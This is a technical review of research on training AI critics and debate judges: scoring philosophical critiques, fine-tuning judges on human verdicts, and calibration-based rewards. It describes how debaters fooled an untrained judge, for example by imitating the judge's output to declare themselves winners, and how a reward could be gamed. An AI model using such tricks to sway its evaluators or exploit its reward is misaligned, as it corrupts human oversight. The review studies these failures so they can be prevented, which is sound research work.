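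The average also keeps information that is lost when only the most likely digit is used. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, using only its most likely digit left 17% of the pairs tied, compared with 35% for a small Llama model. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging usually works better, but the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset. A scale from 0 to 9 is convenient because each rating is one digit, though a team with time could try others.

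### What the model loses by not reasoning first

Before training anything, the researchers found on a small sample that models ranked philosophical arguments only somewhat less accurately in a single pass than when they reasoned first. Untrained Qwen had a ranking error of 0.108 with single-pass scores and 0.100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three runs. For Opus 4.8, the errors were 0.065 and 0.050. Anthropic doesn't release the model's token probabilities, so the researchers got its single-pass scores by turning off extended thinking, asking for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaging eight answers.

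Without written reasoning, Qwen's error is 9% higher and Opus's is 30% higher. The small increase for Qwen is what matters for a project that trains Qwen. But written reasoning may help more as models get better at this kind of argument, in which case a team that starts from a stronger model should not assume that single-pass scores are nearly as accurate. This is a guess, because the sample was small and the Opus score came from a workaround.

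Other evidence also suggests that written reasoning has helped judges less than one would expect. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, scoring without reasoning beat scoring with it in 30 of 40 comparisons. They attribute this to the model putting nearly all its probability on one digit after arguing for a verdict, so that averaging adds little information. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The models are old and mostly small, and the task was to judge chatbot answers. The result also reversed for most models when they picked the better of two answers without scoring them. One small judge model's accuracy on that task fell from 75% to 33% without reasoning.

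Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without extended thinking on LMCA. Opus 4.1's ranking error was 0.086 with thinking and 0.090 without, while Sonnet 4's was 0.112 with thinking and 0.098 without. The margins of error are about 0.02, so neither difference means much. All these models reasoned step by step in their answers even without extended thinking, so the comparison tested only the effect of additional reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

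One drawback of a single-pass critic is that it gives only a score, with no reasons for a reader to check. When Opus 4 rated the bad Aunt Dahlia critique at 0.9, anyone could read its explanation and find the sentence where it went wrong.

### A bell curve around the expert's rating

The researchers kept Qwen's 27 billion original parameters fixed and trained a rank-16 adapter. For each training critique, a loss function compares the model's probabilities for the ten digits with the expert's rating, and training adjusts the adapter to reduce the loss. They chose this loss function to avoid the faults of two simple alternatives.

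The first method rounds the expert's rating to a digit and treats that digit as the only right answer. *REAL* (2026) objects that this standard practice ignores the order of the scores. If the expert's digit is 4, a model that puts 10% on 4 and the rest on 5 gets the same loss as one that puts 10% on 4 and the rest on 9.

The second is to compare only the model's average with the rating. This takes the order of the digits into account, but very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. If the expert's rating is 0.5, a model can get a perfect result by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which amounts to predicting that the critique is either worthless or flawless. Such a score is also unstable, because if a slight change of wording shifted the split to 40% on 0 and 60% on 9, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

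The researchers instead turned each rating into a small bell curve over the ten digits and trained the model to match the whole curve. If $r$ is the expert's rating and $\sigma$ is the width of the curve in digits, the usual form of such a target is

$$q_d = \frac{e^{-(d-9r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-(k-9r)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between target and model:

$$L = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \ln p_d$$

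The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the target's. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a digit that has a high probability in the target.

Take an expert rating of 0.5 and, for illustration, a width of one digit. The center of the curve is at 4.5. The target puts 35% on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, about 2% on each of 2 and 7, and almost nothing on the rest. Here is how three sets of model probabilities do against it:

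| Model's probabilities | Score | Squared error of the score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the bell curve | 0.5 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 10% on every digit | 0.5 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 49% on 0, 49% on 9, 0.25% on each other digit | 0.5 | 0 | 5.99 |

A loss on the average is the same for these predictions. Cross-entropy is much lower for the first, and the prediction that puts its probability on the extremes has a higher cross-entropy than one that spreads it evenly.

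The curve also penalizes a near miss much less than a distant one, which is appropriate because experts are unsure of their own ratings, especially in the middle of the scale. And it preserves differences that rounding would erase. For example, two experts gave the approval-voting critique overall ratings of 0.29 and 0.35. Both round to the digit 3, but the curve for 0.29 puts more weight on 2 than on 4, and the curve for 0.35 does the opposite.

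Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, had already used nearly the same method to train models that estimate how likely a statement is, given some context. They likewise warn that a loss on the average alone doesn't determine the individual probabilities. Two of their additions could help with expert ratings, though nobody has reported trying them on LMCA.

Experts can rate the same item differently. Four experts gave the critique about the person born without legs overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A single curve around the average would be centered on 0.63, a rating none of them gave. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had several estimates for each of their model-labelled examples, so they made a curve for each estimate and mixed the curves, giving more weight to estimates with better reasoning.

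They also add a loss on pairs. When they know which of two items should score higher, they penalise the model unless it scores that item higher by at least a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.60 for the better item and 0.55 for the worse one give a loss of 0.05. LMCA's ranking error compares critiques of the same position, while the bell-curve loss treats each critique separately, so adding a pair loss would make training more like the test. The pair loss can't replace the bell-curve loss, because it too leaves the individual probabilities undetermined.

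### Gains on five splits

The researchers split their critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate critic on each training set. Each critic went through its training set of about 343 critiques three times. The researchers then compared each critic on its test set with untrained Qwen, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model. The two Claude models could reason before rating, and the researchers averaged three ratings from each model for every critique.

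All five trained critics had a lower ranking error than untrained Qwen, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the improvement. They closed about half of the gap between untrained Qwen and Opus 4.8, and often did as well as Sonnet 4.5. This is a good result because the critic is a fairly small model that outputs a single digit, while the two larger models could think first and had three attempts at each critique. The splits all come from the same dataset, so the results are only weak evidence of how the critic would do on arguments from elsewhere.

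Three epochs were too few. The fit between the critic's scores and the ratings in its own training set was only 0.20 after three epochs, compared with 0.98 after twelve. The researchers reran split 4 for twelve epochs, setting aside a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left 262 critiques to train on.

| Ranking error on split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
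| Original English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Three epochs of training cut the error on the English critiques by 31%, and twelve epochs on less data cut it by 52%. The critic's results on new examples kept improving even though it could nearly reproduce its training ratings (a fit of 0.98). Such a close fit often goes with worse results on new examples.

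The critic's ranking error of 0.0532 is close to the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 scored in the small test of single-pass scores, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different sets of critiques, and ranking error depends heavily on the set. A critic that gets every pair in the wrong order will have almost no error if every critique of a position is rated near zero, but a large error if half are excellent and half are worthless. The 0.0532 also comes from one split, and the other four might have gained less from longer training. Running all five splits for twelve epochs and scoring Opus on the same test sets would show how close the critic is to Opus.

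### Hidden ability or one expert's habits

The researchers conclude that current models are "pretty under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning. On this view, Qwen could already tell good critiques from bad ones better than its answers to an ordinary prompt suggested, and training brought out that ability. This is plausible, because 343 ratings are too few to teach a model much philosophy.

Expert ratings can teach a model the rater's standards. The prompt contains a short guide to the overall rating but leaves out most of the LMCA rubric, including its rules for appeals to authority and ambiguous positions. A model could learn such rules from the ratings. Putting the full rubric or some rated examples in the prompt might then produce some of the improvement without any training. I would want to see that comparison before crediting all of the gain to fine-tuning.

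 Without it, the study can't separate what training taught the model from what a better prompt would have told it.

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues that a prompt conveys only the part of an expert's intuition that the expert can put into words, and that the most important judgments are often the hardest to articulate. In the company's first attempt, models trained on labels from non-experts performed poorly, which supports paying experts to do the labeling.

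Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so a critic model can improve on the test sets by learning habits peculiar to her. The dataset has nearly 700 additional ratings of critiques that already had one, which can be used to check for this. If training also moved the model's scores closer to the other experts' ratings, the model would have learned something more general than Cooper's taste.

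### Did the critic learn to spot model-written text?

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques, most of which were written by language models. In one test set, the expert rated 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques at 0.1 or lower, which the researchers call junk. Untrained Qwen gave the model-written ones an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above. The human-written ones averaged 0.62, with 10% at 0.9 or above. After training, Qwen scored none of the junk critiques at 0.9 or above.

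Untrained Qwen may have overrated fluent, confident prose, and training may have taught it to rate such prose lower. A critic could do well on LMCA that way because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, but it would fail on a good critique by a model or a bad one by a person. There is also a more innocent explanation for the 29%, which is that some of the junk critiques are in LMCA because other model judges overrated them.

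The researchers tested the suspicion by rewording the critiques. The trained critics kept their advantage over the untrained model, and each reworded critique got almost the same score as its original. This rules out the simplest worry, that the critics had memorised phrases from the training set.

The paraphrase test doesn't rule out subtler cues, because a paraphrase usually keeps a critique's length, the order of its points and the kind of objection it makes. Language models may repeat certain kinds of objection as well as certain phrases. The untrained model's scores also hardly changed under paraphrase. If fluent wording had caused it to overrate poor model-written critiques, a real change of style should have changed those scores. So either wording was never the main cause, or the paraphrases kept too much of the original style to be a strong test.

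Translation into Mandarin changes the surface of the text much more, and the results were less clear. On two of the five splits, the trained critic did worse than the untrained model on the translated critiques. The researchers suspect that three epochs were too few. The twelve-epoch run on split 4 fits this, since the critic's error was almost the same in Mandarin as in English. But split 4 had already improved in Mandarin after three epochs, and nobody has shown that longer training fixes the two splits that got worse.

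A more direct test would compare critiques by the same kind of author. If the ranking error also falls when both critiques in every pair are written by models, the critic's advantage can't come from telling human writing from model writing. Pairs that share most of their wording but differ in one step of the argument would be even harder to rank by style.

### Better ranking without evidence of calibration

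The study describes LMCA as measuring "calibration to human expert ratings", but its main measure is the ranking error, which ignores the level of the scores. The results therefore don't show that a score of 0.8 from the trained critic corresponds to an expert's 0.8.

Only the figures on junk critiques show whether the critic's scores are at the right level. Untrained Qwen scored these critiques far too high, averaging 0.62 and 0.72 where the expert had given 0.1 or less. After training, none scored 0.9 or above, but that would also be true if the critic gave them all 0.6.

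The bell curve also pulls targets down at the top of the scale and up at the bottom. For a critique with a perfect expert rating, the curve is centered on 9, the highest digit, so it can only spread downward. With a width of one digit, the target's average corresponds to a score of 0.94. With a width of 1.5 digits, it is just under 0.90, so a critic that matched its targets exactly would never give a critique a score as high as 0.9. Similarly, a worthless critique gets a target above zero. This doesn't change the order of the targets, so it needn't increase the ranking error, but anyone who reads the scores as ratings has to correct for it.

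The length of training also affects calibration. A critic that has barely fitted its training ratings, as after three epochs, may bunch its scores together, while one that has nearly memorised them may give new critiques scores that are too extreme. A team could check for both problems with data it already has, by grouping the test critiques by score and comparing each group's average score with the expert's average rating. If the critic will be used as a reward for training other models, the team also needs to know how accurately the critic scores text written to get high scores from it, which can't be learned from how it ranks existing critiques.

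## Training on human verdicts about debates

Few debates come with an expert's rating of every argument. They usually have only a verdict, in which a judge picks a side and may also state their confidence. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo on such verdicts to produce the judge in the story debate about missionaries and money. This is the most direct test so far of whether a critic can learn from whole debates, though the model is now several generations old. Training made the judge more accurate and its confidence nearly calibrated. But the judge seems to have relied mostly on the evidence that debaters quoted, so the experiment is weaker evidence that it learned to follow reasoning.

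### Judging a story without reading it

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The team tested on the hard ones, which careful readers answer correctly but most people miss when they have only 45 seconds with the text. The judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' speeches.

A judge who can't read the story can't tell when a debater invents part of the plot, so a program checks each quotation against the text and marks whether it is genuine. Quotations are the only part of a speech that the judge can be sure of. The known answer then shows whether the judge chose correctly.

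### Faults of the untrained judge

The project's first round used debates in which each side gave a single speech. The team chose GPT-4-Turbo as the judge because weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, were too error-prone. But GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was badly calibrated. The probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and the confidence percentages it wrote were only loosely related to how often it was right. Khan and colleagues also found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident. In some of their debates, swapping the order of the two answers reversed its verdict, yet it stayed more than 98% confident.

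Its second fault was a tendency to side with a lone consultant. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), a talk about the project, describes an extreme case from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. This tendency makes any comparison between debate and consultancy unreliable, because the judge does badly in consultancy by trusting the lone speaker, and debate then looks good simply because it has two speakers.

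Simple tricks also misled the judge. Its error rate rose by 10 percentage points when the debater with the wrong answer began and ended a speech by restating the question and that answer. The effect was the same when that debater ended the speech with a line that imitated the judge's output and declared that debater the winner.

### Learning to predict the human judge

As a remedy, the team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier projects. In each training example, the input is a transcript and the output is the name of the side the human judge favoured, followed by the judge's confidence. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' project were mostly people, while those in Khan and colleagues' project were language models.

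These human judges weren't perfectly calibrated either. Michael and colleagues' judges had an expected calibration error of 0.11 after debates between people and 0.17 after consultancies by people. In the debates, they were overconfident when they reported more than 90% confidence and underconfident when they reported less. Khan and colleagues' judges, who could report at most 95% confidence, were underconfident in debates. The two sets of labels therefore had somewhat different calibration errors, some of which may have cancelled out.

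In the examples taken from Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the model also saw only the first speech, but the label was the verdict a person gave after the third. This could teach a model to be as confident after one speech as a person is after three. Arnesen and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate, that extra rounds had made little difference to accuracy in earlier experiments, and that the trained judge still had "near-ideal calibration scores".

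### Confidence from the debaters' names

The trained judge writes a debater's name and a percentage, but the probability it assigns to each name was a better guide to its confidence. In the first round of the project, the team used these probabilities instead of the written percentage and got a nearly perfect calibration curve. This surprised them because the same method had failed before training. They suggest that training spread the uncertainty in the human percentages to the model's choice of name.

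A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning penalises the model with a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the name in the label. If human judges favoured the first debater in 70 of 100 similar transcripts, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that debater's name a probability of 70%. But the model learns to write the percentages people write, and people who write 95% are not right 95% of the time. This would also explain why the mismatched labels did little harm. If the first speech leaves the final verdict open, the name gets a middling probability however sure each person was by the end.

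Calibration was worse when the team trained on the correct answers instead of the human verdicts, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They think this is because correct answers come without confidences. But if the scoring rule fully explained the good calibration, correct answers should have worked at least as well, because the probability the model gives a name would then match the chance that the debater is right, rather than just the chance that a person would say so. Perhaps the dataset was too small. A model that goes through a small set of correct answers twice may start to memorise them and drift towards extreme probabilities. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts are wrong, so training on them penalises extreme probabilities. The finding comes from one model and one kind of question, so a team with both kinds of label should try both.

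The clearest figures on the effect of training come from the single-speech debates, where accuracy rose from 69% to 74% and the Brier score fell from 0.29 to 0.17. The untrained judge's score was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%. About two thirds of the reduction was possible without training, because a judge that is right 69% of the time and always reports 69% confidence scores 0.21. At 74% accuracy, constant confidence would score 0.19. The trained judge scored better than that, so its confidence did carry some information about which verdicts to trust.

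The 5-point gain in accuracy is also no larger than what methods without fine-tuning can give. Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on their debates by about 6 points when they put a few solved examples in the prompt, and by 4 points when they took a majority vote over several judgments. The stronger argument for fine-tuning is that it removed faults that matter when someone is trying to win the judge over. After fine-tuning, the two tricks no longer affected the judge, and it no longer favoured consultants.

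The team trained the judge on debates and consultancies together and reports no judge trained on only one kind, so it is unclear which kind made the judge less likely to believe the consultant. The consultancies seem the more likely cause, since in them a person often rejected the only speaker. Training a second judge on the 851 debates alone would show whether a critic needs examples of one-sided argument.

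### Training debaters against the judge

The team wanted to use the judge's scores as the reward for training debaters. This is a harder test of the judge than scoring existing transcripts, because training reinforces anything that raises the judge's score, including tricks nobody thought to check for.

The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The team first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates. They then trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. To get these pairs, they had one debater write two versions of each of its speeches. Two openings with two follow-ups each produced four transcripts, which the judge scored.

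Suppose the judge's confidence in this debater is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two transcripts that contain the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that contain the second. The openings then score 0.7 and 0.4, the averages of their transcripts. If $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the scores of two speeches, the training target for how strongly to prefer the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(C_0-C_1)}}$$

with $\gamma = 7$ for debate. For the two openings the target is 0.89. For follow-ups that score 0.8 and 0.6 it is 0.80, and for speeches that score 0.51 and 0.49 it is only 0.53. Ordinary DPO would treat all three pairs as clear wins. In a comparison of reward formulas, the three that used the judge's confidence all produced stronger debaters than the one that used only which speech scored higher. So the confidence was useful in itself, beyond the verdict.

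Over training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions also rose by 4 percentage points between the first and last versions of the debater, even though the judge stayed fixed and the training did not reward debaters for making it accurate.

Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end. It had learned to discount consultants' arguments, and at first it discounted them too much, probably because its training examples came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, while the new consultant was a much smaller model. Arnesen and colleagues mention this change of speakers as a possible cause, along with the new consultant's lower skill. A critic calibrated on one group of arguers may need to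 be checked again when the arguers change.

Differences in the speeches may explain why debate training helped. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the first version did. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer than its first version, though that trend is noisy, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first speech.

The team also had GPT-4o judge the speeches without extra training. Each debater version's win rate with GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 with its win rate under the trained judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The debaters had apparently learned to argue in ways that convince models in general, while the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, and they could agree about who argues best while often being wrong about the answer. If the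 only goal is to rank debaters, the newer GPT-4o would have given almost the same order as the trained judge, with no extra training.

### Two sides without a rebuttal

To find out why debate beat consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy that let the judge hear both sides. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the two scores are averaged. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over the versions of the speaker. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the initial debater, given a free choice, defended the correct answer.

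| Setting | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the advantage comes from hearing both sides. Scoring a case for each answer adds 4 points, and seeing the cases together adds another 3. Everything else about debate, including the chance to reply, adds the remaining 2 points, almost entirely on the harder questions.

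Even those 2 points may have little to do with rebuttal. The judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where neither side can reply, as after debates with two. In a one-speech debate the judge reads the same thing as in double consultancy, so any difference must come from how the speakers were trained. The judge was still more accurate with the debaters during the second half of training. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by discouraging weak speeches during training, since a baseless claim does badly next to a well-supported one.

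Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that their untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge was much more accurate when the debaters could give only quotations than when they could add arguments, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. This is a serious limit for a critic of reasoning, because a judge can reach 77% on these questions by comparing the two sides' quotations, without assessing whether a rebuttal succeeds. Scoring the philosophical critiques in LMCA requires that assessment, since there are no verified quotations to rely on. To test whether a judge can make it, one could replace good rebuttals in the transcripts with irrelevant ones and see whether the judge's confidence changes.

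### Correct answers as labels

Anthropic had trained a debate judge a year earlier, using correct answers instead of human verdicts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a judge and debaters at the same time on QuALITY questions, all starting from Claude 2. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's. The judge learned to predict the correct answer, and the debaters learned to raise the judge's preference for their side.

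On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. To check that this came from reading the arguments, Radhakrishnan trained a second, "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the speeches. Its accuracy stayed at about 67%. The blind judge could evidently often guess correctly from the wording, but training didn't improve its guesses on new questions, so the first judge's improvement must come from using the speeches better. After training, the first judge also lost less accuracy when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer.

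The gain of nearly 5 points is about the same as Arnesen and colleagues got from human verdicts. The models, debaters and questions differ, so comparing the gains doesn't show which labels are better for accuracy. Radhakrishnan didn't measure calibration, and stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate.

Khan and colleagues compared two training targets in a small test with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 569 examples from the human debates. Training the judge to output the letter of the correct answer improved it, but training it to reproduce the human judge's written reasoning before answering made it worse than it was without training. They suspect that imitating human deliberation kept the model from learning to deliberate in its own way. They also had to delete the human judge's last question from each transcript, because judges often wrote there which way they were leaning. Any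 team that trains on interactive debates needs to check for similar hints of the verdict.

### Knowing more than the judge

All of these experiments use reading comprehension, where a debater's expertise is access to a text that the judge lacks. A short quotation can often give the judge the missing information. When an expert knows more mathematics than the judge, or reasons better, quoting a passage may not help the judge follow the argument. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their judge was a much stronger model than the debaters. They also warn that stronger debaters might find ways to confuse the judge or prolong a debate, which their small debaters may have been unable to do.

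George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, tested debaters who were more capable than the judge but had no hidden text to draw on. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and law. They fine-tuned the judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers, and a blind judge on the same questions without the debates. On 1,000 test questions, a GPT-3.5 judge scored 73% with debates and 69% without, and a GPT-4o mini judge scored 79% and 73%. Choosing the best of four candidate speeches at each turn raised the GPT-3.5 judge's score to 75%.

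The judge had to be trained, since an untrained GPT-3.5 judge never did better with debates than the trained blind judge did without them. The quality of the training debates also mattered. The method failed when George and colleagues trained judges on debates between debaters of varying skill, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, and they presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates. This could happen because, when the arguments rarely help to predict the answer, a model can lower its training loss just by guessing from the question. Comparing the judge with a blind judge trained on the same examples is a simple way to detect this.

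These models are all old, and *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* points out that most published debate experiments also used old models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, used much newer models and found that debate helped once the judge was above a certain level of capability. A judge trained today would probably start with fewer of GPT-4-Turbo's faults, and we don't yet know how much human verdicts would still improve it.

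## Training on questions with known answers

In mathematics and programming, labels from an answer key can replace human verdicts. The critic assesses a model's solutions without seeing the key and receives a reward when its assessment matches the labels.

A critic that outputs only a score doesn't need reinforcement learning when the label is known. As *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out, training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when the critic writes out its reasoning before scoring, because nobody has to supply examples of good reasoning. The critic makes several attempts at each assessment, and training makes the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning might also compensate for LMCA's shortage of written explanations, though the experiments below all use answer keys.

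### Errors in the labels

Labels from an answer key contain mistakes, mostly correct answers marked as incorrect. *HSRM* (2026), which trains critics on a model's internal states, used a program to label about 255,000 sampled solutions. A language model then rechecked the labels and changed 3.1% of them. Of the 7,788 changes, 7,650 were from incorrect to correct, because the program had failed to recognise right answers in an unusual form.

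*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports the same bias in other rule-based checkers. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. A critic trained on these labels could learn to treat unusual notation as a sign of a mistake. Since nearly all the errors are among the rejected answers, rechecking only those would remove most of the bias.

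### Rating two solutions at once

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called the Explanatory Verifier. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used the same model to write the solutions for the critic to assess. To keep the labels reliable, they dropped proofs, multiple-choice questions, multi-part questions and any question whose answer wasn't a single number. That left 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 mathematics questions. They later added programming problems, using test cases instead of an answer key.

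Training on a pair works like this:

1. The critic reads the question and two solutions. One may be right, or both, or neither.
2. It writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right).
3. A formula turns each rating $v$ into a probability, $p = 0.1 + 0.08v$.
4. Each rating earns $\ln p$ if the solution is correct and $\ln(1-p)$ if it isn't. The critic's reward is the sum for the two solutions.
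5. The critic makes 16 attempts at the same pair. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.

The formula keeps $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so that a single confident mistake can't produce an enormous penalty.

| Rating $v$ | Probability $p$ | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
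|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 8 | 0.74 | −0.30 | −1.35 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule for $p$, so a critic that believes a solution is 80% likely to be correct gets the highest expected reward when $p = 0.8$. That requires a rating of $(0.8 - 0.1)/0.08 = 8.75$, which has an expected reward of −0.500, compared with −0.510 for a rating of 8. Converting a rating to a probability therefore requires the formula for $p$, not division by 10. The scale also can't distinguish between levels of confidence above 90%, so a critic that is 92% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer 10.

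Garg and colleagues chose the logarithm because, they say, squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. They report no comparison, and because they limit $p$, their reward penalizes extreme ratings about as lightly as squared error would. Moving from a rating of 5 to a rating of 10 gains 0.59 if the solution is correct and loses 1.61 if it isn't, so the move raises the expected reward once the critic is more than 73% sure the solution is correct. With squared error on $v/10$, the threshold would be 75%.

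The first stage of training, on mathematics alone, ran for 240 steps. When the team added programming problems, the critic's ratings bunched around 5 and its reasoning often hit the length limit. A rating of 5 is reasonable when the critic can't tell whether a solution works, so the bunching may show that the reward was working as intended on problems that were too hard. The team doubled the length limit, removed the hardest problems and trained for another 120 steps.

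### What the trained verifier could do

Before training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every solution a 10, and about half the solutions were correct whatever the rating. After training, the ratings spread out and followed the share of correct solutions much more closely. Garg and colleagues show this only in a chart and report no calibration error or Brier score, so their critic is hard to compare with others. Such a chart also needs the right reference line, because if a perfectly trained critic rates a set of solutions 9, 82% of them would be correct, not 90%.

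The critic also got better at recognising pairs in which both solutions were wrong. This matters because majority voting, the usual way to choose among several answers, fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Qwen3-8B tended to repeat one wrong answer on problems it failed to solve in 16 attempts.

The team used this ability by having the critic rate two solutions and asking for more only if it rated both wrong. With few solutions per problem, this was more accurate than a majority vote. With many, it was about as accurate but used fewer tokens. The critic could also rate solutions by a larger model. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it helped Qwen3-32B reach 77% accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used.

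Its written explanations were less clearly useful. The team gave them to models that had to produce a final answer after seeing two candidates. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 65% to 71% on AIME 2025 and from 77% to 80% on AIME 2024. Two Qwen models changed by no more than 2 points on either test. Each year's AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is about two problems.

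### Why a reward for correctness isn't enough

A simpler reward, 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, would make the critic overconfident if the probability it gives a verdict is read as a score. Suppose it thinks a solution has a 60% chance of being correct. If it always answers "correct" in such cases, it is right 60% of the time. If it answers "correct" in a random 60% of them and "incorrect" in the rest, it is right 52% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of the likelier verdict towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts overconfidence from such rewards for the same reason.

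Damani and colleagues showed the problem in models that answer a question and then state how confident they are. After training that rewarded only correct answers, their model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had an expected calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer.

Their remedy is RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

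$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$, stating a confidence of $p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model can't raise its expected reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose correctness it can predict with more certainty.

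The logarithm would not be safe here, because a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Explanatory Verifier can use a logarithm because it doesn't write the solutions it rates, so it can't make them easier to rate by making them worse.

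With RLCR, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed nearly the same, at 62.1%. On six datasets outside the training topic, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for the scores to serve as probabilities.

These figures concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A critic has to judge reasoning it didn't produce, which could be harder. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise well partly because the same model solves the problem and judges the solution, so it can draw on what it worked out while solving it.

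For comparison, they also trained a second model that is closer to a critic. It read the first model's solutions and predicted, without writing any reasoning, whether the answer key would mark them correct. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other datasets, where its AUROC was only 0.58. In a similar experiment on mathematics, it ranked solutions better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, but outside mathematics it was again close to chance. A critic trained on one subject's answer key may therefore perform well on that subject but poorly on others.

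Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested RLCR on a wider set of mathematics problems. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 but also reduced accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. Their variant recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Rewarding a reviewer for correcting others

Two recent methods train models to read other answers before giving their own, as they would in a debate. *MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between three models that answer a question and three reviewers that read those answers and write new ones. All six are adapters on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. *MADA-RL* calls the reviewers critics, but they don't output scores.

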